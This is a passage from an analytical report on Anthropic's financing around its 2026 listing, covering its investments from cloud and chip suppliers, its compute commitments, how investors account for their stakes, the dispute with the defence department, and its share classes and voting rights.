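*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon invested about $8 billion in instalments from 2023. By the time of the listing, Amazon had put in about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. Seven suppliers, including Google, then bought another $26 billion of shares in November 2026 at $83 each, the same price the public paid. The amounts in the table for that sale come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

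| Company | Investment | What Anthropic buys | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion since 2023, and up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion of cloud services, May 2026 to April 2036 | New money arrives as Anthropic reaches targets for compute capacity |
| Google | About $33 billion since 2023, and up to $10 billion more | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services, April 2026 to July 2033 | New money depends on revenue targets and on conditions in other compute contracts |
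| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion promised in late 2025, and $1 billion of shares in November 2026 | At least $47.2 billion of cloud services, November 2026 to June 2033 | Both companies agreed the investment and the purchases in the same month |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion promised in late 2025, and $10 billion of shares in November 2026, possibly the same money | Chips, mostly through cloud providers | Anthropic's cloud spending pays for Nvidia's chips |
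| Broadcom | $1 billion of shares in November 2026, and up to $42 billion of credit | Leased equipment, for about $125.2 billion over five years | Anthropic can use the credit only to pay Broadcom's rent |
| AMD | $2.5 billion of shares in November 2026, out of up to $5 billion | Chips, under an agreement of July 2026 | The supply agreement includes the share purchases |
| SpaceXAI | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity, into 2029 | None |

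Google originally promised Anthropic a further $20 billion, available until December 2030. That amount fell to $10 billion when Google used its option to buy shares in the November sale (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The money depends on revenue targets, which Anthropic has usually exceeded, and on a condition concerning Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties. A condition of that kind could let an investor discourage a lab from dealing with a competitor. It could also be routine, such as a requirement that Anthropic has not defaulted on its rent.

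Amazon made its older investments through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Converting all the notes it still holds would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%, but its contract caps its holding at 12% unless Amazon waives the limit, and it chose not to do so at the listing. Its stake rose above the cap anyway because other shares it held converted. When the notes fall due, Amazon can take cash or reduce what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Because the two companies can settle an investment through their ordinary trade, it is harder for outsiders to tell what either is paying.

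Broadcom's credit is tied most closely to its own sales. Under the contract, which Rijo examined, the notes that Broadcom accepts as rent carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of certain terms. Each quarter, the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid. After five years, Anthropic would owe $1.56 billion on a $1 billion note at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. A company with plenty of cash has little reason to borrow at these rates, so Anthropic may have wanted the notes mainly as insurance.

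These links have probably changed few decisions so far, because Anthropic needed the compute anyway. They would matter more if Anthropic already had enough compute, because a lab that needed cash might then take Amazon capacity it could not use, just to get the next $5 billion.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $390 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they include different things. Kahn (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026) used the October 2026 prospectus to put future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Adding chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion.

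Anthropic's contracts with the four suppliers add up to $389.9 billion: $110 billion for Amazon, $114.5 billion for Google, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. The first three amounts are minimum payments, but the SpaceXAI amount is a maximum because either side can cancel early. The firm minimum was therefore $269.4 billion, plus whatever Anthropic owes SpaceXAI before it can cancel.

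Anthropic amended its prospectus twice in the following two weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the first amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion for all its purchase commitments and leases. The second raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Between the October filing and the final prospectus, Google's minimum rose by almost $7 billion and Microsoft's by more than $2 billion.

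| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn, October 2026 | Minimums for three cloud providers, plus the maximum for SpaceXAI |
| $475 billion | Kahn, October 2026 | The same four, plus smaller cloud providers such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $517 billion | The Information, before the listing | Compute deals signed over 11 months |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire, November 2026 | Signed contracts at their maximum value |
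| $750 billion | Kahn, October 2026 | Cloud purchases and chip leases, at the upper end |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, November 2026 | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |

The last figure is the best guide to the size of Anthropic's plans, but it overstates what the company must pay regardless of events. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) relays an estimate that about $213.8 billion of the first amended total covers deals that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a partner financing a data centre. That leaves roughly $680 billion. AIStockWire classes only $441.7 billion as non-cancellable, though it counts fewer contracts. The amount Anthropic must pay regardless probably lies between these two figures.

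Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and expects this to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Even the larger total may not include this purchase, because Anthropic excludes it from its table of contractual obligations on the grounds that the price depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver and how Anthropic uses it.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

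Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to buy about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, while its own bills for the 12 months from the end of September come to $70.7 billion. Anthropic has begun to offer lower rates to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which passes some of the risk to them.

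Anthropic can easily pay those bills for now. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counted $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales in November raised about $117 billion more. Together, these would cover the year's bills three and a half times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised.

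Anthropic's commitments are harder to cover over a longer period. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030. If it spent all $249 billion of its cash on them, it would still need about $203 billion from new investors or from its business, after paying staff and all other costs. Raising that much is quite possible, because its revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter and growing very quickly. It would be much harder if a price war halved what customers paid for each answer, because the suppliers' bills would stay the same.

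In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a lab has to order compute years before it knows how much it can sell. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile, meaning it saw only about a one-in-ten chance of slower growth. That is prudent for a single forecast, but Anthropic has since signed far larger contracts. How safe those are depends on whether its forecasts for 2030 are any better than its forecasts for 2026, when demand took it by surprise.

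Commitments like these work much like debt. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay most or all of the difference. Unlike an ordinary lender, the supplier must first provide the capacity. Once it has, a lab that cannot pay needs the supplier to agree to a delay or a reduction, and the supplier can ask for something in return, such as cheaper shares, a longer contract or a promise to train the next model on its chips. The supplier doesn't need exclusive rights to have this leverage. The leverage is weak while Anthropic has $249 billion, but it would quickly become strong if investors lost confidence and revenue fell at the same time.

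Having several suppliers could make such a negotiation harder. Suppose a lab owes three suppliers 40 each but can pay only 90 in total. All three could accept 30 and keep a valuable customer. But each would do better if it insisted on 40 while the other two accepted 25. If all three insist on 40, the lab fails and each may get less than 30. A single supplier owed 120 could not shift the loss to other suppliers, so it would have a clearer reason to accept 90.

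### Moving work between chips

Anthropic has adapted Claude to Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, but the work is ongoing. In September 2025 it described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One came from the software that translates programs for Google's TPUs, which sometimes made Claude drop the most likely next word. Engineers took weeks to find the causes, partly because the symptoms differed between types of chip, which gave them more to check than a lab using only one type would have had.

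That account covered only the running of finished models. Moving a large training run is harder, for the reasons given earlier, and little public evidence shows how long Anthropic would need. The company can probably shift everyday customer requests between chips fairly easily, but it probably plans its largest training runs for a particular system long in advance. If so, a supplier has the most leverage over Anthropic during a training run and much less over the part of the business that earns revenue.

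Besides the engineering work, switching suppliers requires another supplier with chips available. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, about half its compute bill for the quarter. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. The extra cost helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic could therefore buy compute elsewhere, but at a high price. A supplier that knew this could have raised its own price somewhat without giving Anthropic reason to leave.

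Anthropic's suppliers are also less varied than their number suggests. Only Amazon rents out Trainium on a large scale. Broadcom helps Google design and produce TPUs, so equipment leased from Broadcom may leave Anthropic just as reliant on Google's technology. The Nvidia-based suppliers, which include Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, are much easier to substitute for one another. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares in November, makes nearly all of these chips. Anthropic named its dependence on Taiwan as a risk, and signing with another cloud provider does not reduce that dependence.

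Some contracts let Anthropic leave if a supplier fails to deliver. For instance, it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not handed over. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late. Cancelling would save money but would not produce any chips, so in a shortage, a lab with this right will probably wait for the late capacity.

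### The dispute with the defence department

Early in 2026, a US government order put pressure on Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic had refused to let the defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

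Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have forced them to stop renting computers to Anthropic, reselling Claude and perhaps investing in the company. Anthropic could have lost most of its compute within days. Using several providers would not have helped, because the military could put pressure on all of them.

None of the three providers cut Anthropic off. The formal notice in early March was narrower than the announcement and concerned the use of Claude in military contracts. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the defence department, and Google and Amazon soon gave similar assurances about non-defence work. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. A federal judge in California blocked the designation on 26 March, but in April an appeals court in Washington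 refused to suspend a second designation made under a different law.

The suppliers' contracts are better evidence than their statements. Google agreed in March to invest $10 billion and to supply at least $100 billion of cloud services. Broadcom's agreement to accept notes as payment for rent took effect on 31 March, and Amazon signed its own investment and supply contracts in April. Lawyers had presumably been working on these deals for months, but all three companies could have waited for the courts before committing.

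Amazon and Google had good commercial reasons, since they owned large stakes in Anthropic and earned fees from selling Claude. Their main joint contract for Pentagon cloud services, shared with Microsoft and Oracle, is capped at $9 billion over several years, while Anthropic's new contract with Amazon alone is worth an average of $11 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the military also buys other things from these companies, and the government could have punished them in other ways. They may also have worried that the administration would aim its next demand at them.

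Suppliers may have pressed Anthropic in private. Reuters reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some investors wanted Anthropic to de-escalate. Anthropic nevertheless kept both restrictions and went to court. If its suppliers asked it to give way, they either did not threaten to withhold anything or did not succeed.

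The episode is encouraging for Anthropic, but it was an easy test in one respect, because the suppliers' financial interests aligned with the lab's independence. The formal order also let them keep nearly all their business with both sides. The suppliers themselves did not resist the restriction on military work. Nobody yet knows what they would do if a court upheld the broader ban, or if Anthropic made a decision that cost them money, such as withdrawing a profitable model for safety reasons.

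### Less dependence or more creditors

Anthropic depends less on any one company than OpenAI did in 2023. No single supplier could shut down Claude, and none has the kind of right Microsoft once had over OpenAI to approve contracts with other suppliers. Anthropic also depends less on its suppliers for sales than it did a few months ago. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and 44% over the first nine months, so their share in the third quarter must have been about 40%.

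Suppliers differ greatly in how much they depend on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the average yearly value of each supply contract with the supplier's total revenue:

| Supplier | Yearly value of Anthropic's commitment, as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
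| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale, a young company that builds data centres, could hardly survive the loss of Anthropic. For Amazon, the loss would barely affect sales but would noticeably lower the value of its shares. The three suppliers that need Anthropic's business least have the strictest minimum payments, while SpaceX, which needs it much more, accepted a contract that Anthropic can cancel. The bargaining model predicts this pattern, but SpaceX can cancel too, and may have wanted that right to take the chips back for its own models.

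Small suppliers bring another risk. Several still have to borrow to build what they have promised, and lenders base their decisions partly on Anthropic's promise to pay. If doubts about Anthropic spread, those suppliers might struggle to borrow and fail to deliver when Anthropic most needed to reassure its customers. A large company such as Google could finish the work with its own money.

Using several suppliers therefore makes Anthropic less dependent on each one while it is growing, but leaves it with more creditors if growth stops. The commitments also limit how much Anthropic would benefit from a glut of chips. Labs can normally demand lower prices in a glut because cloud providers compete for customers, but Anthropic could do so only for capacity beyond its minimum commitments. For several years it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft an average of about $34 billion a year on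 terms it agreed to during a shortage.

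## How investments paid in computing capacity are valued

In an in-kind investment, the investor pays wholly or partly in compute. Microsoft started this way at OpenAI, in what Siegler describes as a trade of compute for a share of profits. The note on this investment in Microsoft's accounts does not separate compute from cash. Anthropic's suppliers have mostly paid cash for their shares.

The same compute can be valued in several ways, and the figures can be far apart. The list price is the published rate, which small customers pay, but a lab, as a very large customer, could normally get a discount. The provider's added cost is what it spends on the electricity, staff and equipment needed to serve the lab, plus any income lost by turning other customers away.

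### A worked example

Suppose a provider gives a lab compute with a list price of $1 billion in exchange for 10% of its shares. The companies can announce that the lab is worth $10 billion after the deal, since $1 billion is a tenth of that. But if the lab could have bought the same compute for $700 million, the deal values it at $7 billion. If the compute costs the provider only $400 million to supply, the provider has bought the shares at a valuation of $4 billion.

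For an employee offered shares in this lab, $7 billion is a better guide to its value than $10 billion. The announced $10 billion would be right only if other investors would pay cash at that valuation. In that case the lab could sell them 7% for $700 million and buy the compute itself, so it would have no reason to give the provider more than 7%. The provider gains from any stake above 4%, because the shares would be worth more than the $400 million it spends. Both sides therefore benefit from a stake between 4% and 7%. A lab that gives up 10% has either bargained badly or can't raise cash at that valuation.

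The announced valuation also affects the value of shares the provider already owns. If it held 10% before the deal, the new shares dilute that holding to 9%, which is worth $900 million at the announced valuation but only $630 million at the lower one. An investor that wants to report a gain may therefore prefer to count its compute at list price.

### Expiry, unused credits and shortages

A lab may not use all the compute it receives. Credits often expire, and a lab whose software runs on a different make of chip from the provider's may struggle to spend them in time. Compute prices also change before the lab has received the full amount. The table varies the example above, and all its figures are invented.

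| Situation | Worth to the lab | Valuation based on that | Cost to the provider | Valuation based on that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $700 million | $7 billion | $400 million | $4 billion |
| 40% of the credits expire unused | $420 million | $4.2 billion | $240 million | $2.4 billion |
| Delivery over four years, with market prices falling 30% a year | $443 million | $4.4 billion | $400 million | $4 billion |
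| Shortage | $1.2 billion | $12 billion | $900 million | $9 billion |
| Glut | $500 million | $5 billion | $150 million | $1.5 billion |

The provider saves money on expired credits only if it can rent the unused machines to somebody else. If it has to keep them ready for the lab, its cost stays close to $400 million. The row on falling prices is based on a deal for a fixed number of chip-hours, a quarter of them each year. Credits worth $1 billion, spent at each year's list price, would protect the lab better because they would buy more compute as prices fell.

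In a shortage, the list price can be too low. The lab might have to pay $1.2 billion to get the same compute quickly from someone else, and the provider has to turn away customers who would have paid $900 million. The provider then has little reason to accept shares unless it expects them to rise. In a glut, buying shares with compute costs the provider little because the machines would otherwise be idle. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid much more for short-term compute than under its long contracts, which suggests that the shortage row was closer to the truth that year.

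Outsiders seldom know what a large buyer pays for computing capacity. Anthropic published its main financing contracts with its prospectus, but Rijo found that the company had blacked out the price of each block of chips. SpaceX's prospectus contains a rare public price, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes as $1.25 billion a month, charged to Anthropic for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. That rate covers more than the chips, and it probably also reflects either side's right to cancel with 90 days' notice.

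The price charged for computing capacity matters even when the investor is a lender. For example, Anthropic can only use its credit from Broadcom to pay rent to Broadcom. If Broadcom charged $1 billion for equipment that Anthropic could have leased elsewhere for $800 million, Anthropic would owe $1.56 billion after five years at the contract's usual 9%. Since Anthropic would have received only $800 million of value, the true interest rate would be about 14% a year. Nobody outside the companies can check whether Broadcom's rent is above the market rate.

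### Four ways to record a stake

Under American accounting rules, how an investor reports its stake in a lab depends mainly on how much influence it has over the lab and whether the shares have a market price.

| Holding | Method | What changes the recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| A lab that the investor controls | Consolidation | The investor adds all the lab's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own |
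| Microsoft's shares in OpenAI | Equity method | OpenAI's book profits and losses, and its sales of new shares |
| Amazon's convertible notes in Anthropic | Fair value | A new estimate each quarter, which reaches profit only when the notes convert |
| Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic, before the listing | Cost, adjusted for observed prices | A sale of similar shares to anyone at a new price |

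Fair value is an estimate of what an asset would sell for, even if nobody trades it. Accountants can use the market price for listed shares, but for a private company's notes they usually have to rely on managers' assumptions, which makes the estimate easier to dispute.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Investors use the equity method when they have significant influence over a company but do not control it. Accounting rules presume significant influence when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes, and they also treat heavy trade between the two companies and technological dependence as signs of it. Microsoft cannot choose OpenAI's directors, but it uses the equity method for its stake, which was about 25% in June 2026, and so accepts that it has significant influence in the accounting sense.

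Microsoft also had to consider whether it controlled OpenAI. For companies like OpenAI, an investor has control if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the company's results and must bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. Microsoft concluded that it did not meet this test for any such investment. If it had met the test for OpenAI, it would have had to exclude its sales to OpenAI from its revenue, because a group cannot count sales to itself.

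Under Microsoft's version of the equity method, its gain or loss depends on how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value. Book values largely exclude investors' expectations of OpenAI's future earnings. If the amount Microsoft would receive fell from $6 billion to $4 billion over a year because OpenAI spent more than it earned, Microsoft would record a $2 billion loss, even if investors had doubled their valuation of OpenAI in the meantime. Something like this happened for two years, with Microsoft recording losses on OpenAI of $1.5 billion in the year to June 2024 and $4.8 billion in the year to June 2025. The loss was still growing in the quarter before the recapitalisation, when it cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, according to the financial news site Parameter.

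The recapitalisation of October 2025 turned the losses into a gain. Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI fell, but the recorded value of each remaining percentage point rose. For example, if an investor owns 30% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, it records its stake at $3 billion. New investors then pay the company $40 billion for a 10% stake. The first investor's share falls to 27%, but net assets rise to $50 billion, so its stake is now recorded at $13.5 billion. It records a dilution gain of $10.5 billion without selling any shares.

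Microsoft's actual gain came from a more complicated version of this. For the quarter in which OpenAI restructured, Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion, or $30.9 billion without the effect of its OpenAI investment. Over the year to June 2026, the investment produced a net gain of $6.5 billion before tax, mostly from dilution.

Microsoft's balance sheet greatly understates how much the company has at stake in OpenAI. In June 2026, it listed all of Microsoft's equity-method holdings combined at $12 billion, less than a tenth of the $135 billion at which Microsoft had publicly valued its OpenAI shares eight months earlier.

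Microsoft also publishes adjusted profit figures that leave out OpenAI, so that investors can follow its ordinary business. This adjustment covers only OpenAI, so the figures still include the $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic that Microsoft (2026) listed among the items that lifted its results in the quarter to June.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon's stake in Anthropic has added billions of dollars to Amazon's reported profit. Amazon invested its first $8 billion through convertible notes. While it holds a note, any rise in the note's value goes into "other comprehensive income", a part of the accounts outside profit. When the note converts into preferred stock, the accumulated gain moves into profit. Conversions in early 2025 and early 2026 added $3.3 billion and $4.5 billion to profit, according to the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

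Amazon kept its Anthropic preferred stock at cost until somebody paid a new price for similar shares. In February 2026 investors bought shares at a valuation of $380 billion, and Amazon raised the value of its preferred stock by $12.3 billion. With the converted notes, this produced a gain of $16.8 billion, more than half of Amazon's pre-tax income for the quarter by Fortune's (2026) calculation. The next funding round, in May, valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and Amazon raised the value of its preferred stock by another $50.5 billion.

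These gains are a poor guide to how well Amazon's own business is doing. The second-quarter gain inflated earnings per share, so analysts at S&P Global (2026) advised readers to look at operating income, which excludes such gains. In the third quarter, operating income at Amazon's cloud business rose by 55%, yet the company's net income fell by 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The main reason for the fall was that profit a year earlier had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

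Amazon's gains from higher estimates of Anthropic's value also brought in no cash. To spend them on data centres, Amazon would have to sell its Anthropic shares or borrow against them. Over the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon's operations produced $42.4 billion less cash than it spent on new equipment and buildings.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported a record profit of $62.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Fortune, about $28.7 billion of it came from raising the value of stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic. The figure does not separate Anthropic from the others. Even so, Google's stake is easier to follow than Amazon's because Google holds shares, while Amazon holds both shares and notes whose conversion terms are secret, as Nolan points out.

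Anthropic recorded losses corresponding to some of these gains. In the first half of 2026 it had an operating loss of $693 million but a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has reported. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to the rising value of convertible notes. According to EconoTimes, this sum also covers derivatives and "simple agreements for future equity", under which an investor pays now for shares to be issued later.

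A lab that borrows through convertible notes can record larger losses as its share price rises. For example, a lab might borrow $1 billion and let the lender convert the loan into 10 million shares, which is $100 a share. If the share price then rises to $500, the lender can claim shares worth $5 billion. The lab has to record a debt of $5 billion and a loss of $4 billion, although it has paid nothing.

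Anthropic's loss reflected a real cost to its other shareholders. The company had promised some investors shares at old prices, so they got a larger part of it than the same money would have bought later. Mowshowitz dismisses the loss as a result of the rising share price, and he is right that it did not threaten the company, whose operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months. Anthropic also might not have grown so quickly without those investors' money.

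OpenAI's 2025 accounts, obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, show a similar gap between an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors explain the pattern as "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge", which is only partly true of Amazon and Anthropic. A rise in the value of the notes Amazon holds creates a loss for Anthropic, but Amazon also made large gains on preferred stock, which Anthropic did not list among the causes of its loss. The timing also differs, because Anthropic records its loss immediately, while Amazon's gain on a note can stay out of its profit for years.

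### Money that returns as cloud revenue

Critics of these partnerships often call them circular financing, meaning that a supplier gives its customer money that comes back as sales. Suppose a provider invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends $6 billion of it on the provider's cloud. The provider reports $6 billion of revenue and, if the compute costs $3.5 billion to supply, an operating profit of $2.5 billion. Its accounts show a stake that cost $10 billion, but its cash has fallen by only $7.5 billion, as if it had paid for part of the stake in compute.

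American accounting rules allow this if the provider delivers the compute and prices the deal honestly. A provider paid in shares must record revenue at the shares' fair value when the contract begins, or at the compute's normal selling price if it cannot estimate that value. In the first example, if the shares are worth about $700 million, the provider should record that much revenue, regardless of its list price. A provider that pays cash for a customer's shares must treat any overpayment as a discount on its sales. If it paid $1 billion for shares worth $700 million and then sold the lab $1 billion of compute, it could report only $700 million of revenue. These rules work well only if someone can estimate the shares' value independently, which is hard when the provider is the only buyer.

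The rules also require Microsoft to report how much it earns from OpenAI, because Microsoft uses the equity method, which makes OpenAI a related party. Google publishes no such figure for Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google includes Anthropic's commitment in its total for all cloud customers without naming Anthropic.

Broadcom is the clearest case of circular financing. It can accept notes as rent, so it could report income from Anthropic years before Anthropic paid any cash. Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed by a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom helps produce those chips, so it profits when Anthropic uses more of them, but it may have to repay the lenders if Anthropic stops paying. Around 2000, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel similarly lent money to their telephone company customers,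 and lost both loans and sales when many of them failed.

The charge that a cloud provider is paying for its own sales is much weaker against Microsoft. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft. OpenAI's revenue that year was only $13.1 billion, so it needed investors' money to pay Microsoft. Little of that money came from Microsoft, which had put in $11.6 billion by September 2025 and only about $300 million more by the following June. Microsoft was mostly receiving money from SoftBank and other investors, and its revenue from OpenAI was at risk if they stopped investing.

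Anthropic's accounts provide the best argument against the critics. By the time it filed its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so customers had paid for most of what it had spent. Cloud companies also supplied a minority of its new capital. They provided $15 billion of the $65 billion it raised in May, and its public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

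Amazon's promised investments fall in between. Its investments and sales rise together because the new investment depends on deliveries of compute. But even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that will cover less than a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

"Circular" fairly describes some arrangements but not the industry as a whole. The word also wrongly suggests that the sales are fake, since the labs do use the compute. A more useful question is whether a lab could keep paying its suppliers if new investment stopped. Anthropic probably could for some time at its 2026 prices and growth, while OpenAI could not have in 2025. However, Anthropic's bills will rise steeply, and the answer for 2030 depends on future revenue, which is still unknown.

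### How a valuable stake changes leverage

A provider with large paper gains has more to lose from a fight with the lab. In the first half of 2026, Amazon increased the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $62.8 billion, more than three times the $18 billion it had invested. If Amazon disrupted Anthropic's work to win a better contract, it would risk those gains as well as the money it invested.

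Since Anthropic's listing, anyone can estimate how much Google would lose if the shares fell. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that they closed at just over $97 on their first day, compared with the offer price of $83. Google's stake, worth about $147 billion at the offer price, gained roughly $25 billion that day. At the closing price, a 10% fall would reduce the stake's value by about $17 billion. If Google expected a late delivery of chips to cause such a fall, it would have to gain more than $17 billion elsewhere, for example through extra sales of Gemini, to benefit from the delay.

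That calculation protects Anthropic against a serious cut-off, but not against hard bargaining. A private argument over chip prices would hardly move the share price, and if Google won, it would keep all the extra income while bearing only its share of the cost to Anthropic's shareholders. A 13.4% shareholder that extracts an extra $1 billion from Anthropic loses about $134 million through its shares, for a net gain of about $866 million.

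Large paper gains can also make a provider more willing to help a lab. If investors began to doubt Anthropic, Amazon might invest more to protect its existing stake. Anthropic could use that in a negotiation, much as a large borrower can with a worried bank. A large stake makes threats against a lab more expensive for a provider, but it also gives the provider a stronger reason to oppose any decision that might lower the lab's share price, including a costly safety measure.

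Accounting rules may affect how much managers worry about a fall in an AI lab's valuation. Amazon and Google have reported huge profits from Anthropic, and now that its shares are listed, they will probably have to report large losses whenever the price falls. Microsoft's profits barely change with OpenAI's valuation, because Microsoft accounts for its stake using the equity method, which ignores that valuation. If OpenAI's valuation halved, Microsoft's shareholders would lose close to $100 billion of potential value, but Microsoft could write off at most the recorded value of its stake, which is $12 billion or less. Managers whose bonuses depend on reported profit might therefore worry less about such a loss at Microsoft than at Amazon, though there is no direct evidence that they do.

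Paying in compute gives the provider more leverage over the lab. A lab can spend cash with any supplier, but it has to spend credits with the provider that issued them, usually before a deadline. By the time the credits run out, the lab's software may depend more on that provider's chips, and the provider can ask for a higher price. The grant may then cost the lab more than it expected when it signed, and the extra cost will appear in its accounts only as a larger cloud bill.

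### What the accounts leave out

A company's accounts show what it owns, owes and earns, but not what it asked for in a deal or what the other side gave up. Microsoft's use of the equity method means that it could influence OpenAI, but doesn't show whether Microsoft changed any decision. The conclusion that Microsoft does not control OpenAI is Microsoft's own judgement, although auditors review it.

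An investor's accounts can be a poor guide even to the size of its stake. In spring 2025 Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $13.8 billion, which Siegler estimated to be 22.4% of the company at its latest valuation. A year later, dividing the recorded value of $74.2 billion by Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in the same way gives 19.5%. At the listing, Amazon actually held 14.6%. The estimates were wrong partly because they combined shares Amazon owned with notes it had not yet converted.

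Companies also have considerable freedom over which customers and contracts they disclose. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release about the chip financing but wrote only "a customer" in its official filing on the guarantee. CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but did not mention it in its filings in the first half of 2026. Regulators sometimes press for more disclosure. After reading SpaceX's draft prospectus, Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked whether the company had considered publishing its contract with Anthropic.

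Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company will probably appear in early 2027. In it, the auditor will have to say which estimates were hardest to check, which the prospectus did not need to include. The auditor may well discuss the fair value of notes, but it will not reveal the conversion prices that Anthropic blacked out, or the revenue and capacity targets on which Google's and Amazon's money depends.

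The most useful missing figure is the price each supplier charges Anthropic for similar compute. SpaceXAI and Microsoft both rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic, but only Microsoft is known to own shares in the company. If Microsoft charged noticeably more for the same chips and cancellation rights, Anthropic would in effect be paying for the investment through its cloud bill. Matching prices would make it much harder to argue that the investment had gotten Microsoft better terms.

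## Voting rights of investors, founders and staff

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own large stakes in the labs but cannot choose the labs' directors. Both labs reserve that power for other people, some of whom could lose it if they left.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has had five classes of common stock since its listing in November 2026. Two of the classes consist of a single share.

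| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees and earlier investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other strategic partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
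| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

General votes decide matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic warned buyers of class A shares that they generally could not affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

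*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the Public Benefit Fund owns 6.5% of the stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts that stake at 846.8 million shares, so Anthropic has about 13 billion shares in all. At least 36% of them are class N, so the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic (2026) announced it had placed with investors in the offering carry only about 7% of general votes. The founders also own about 240 million class A shares each, which together give them roughly another 10% on top of their 50.1%.

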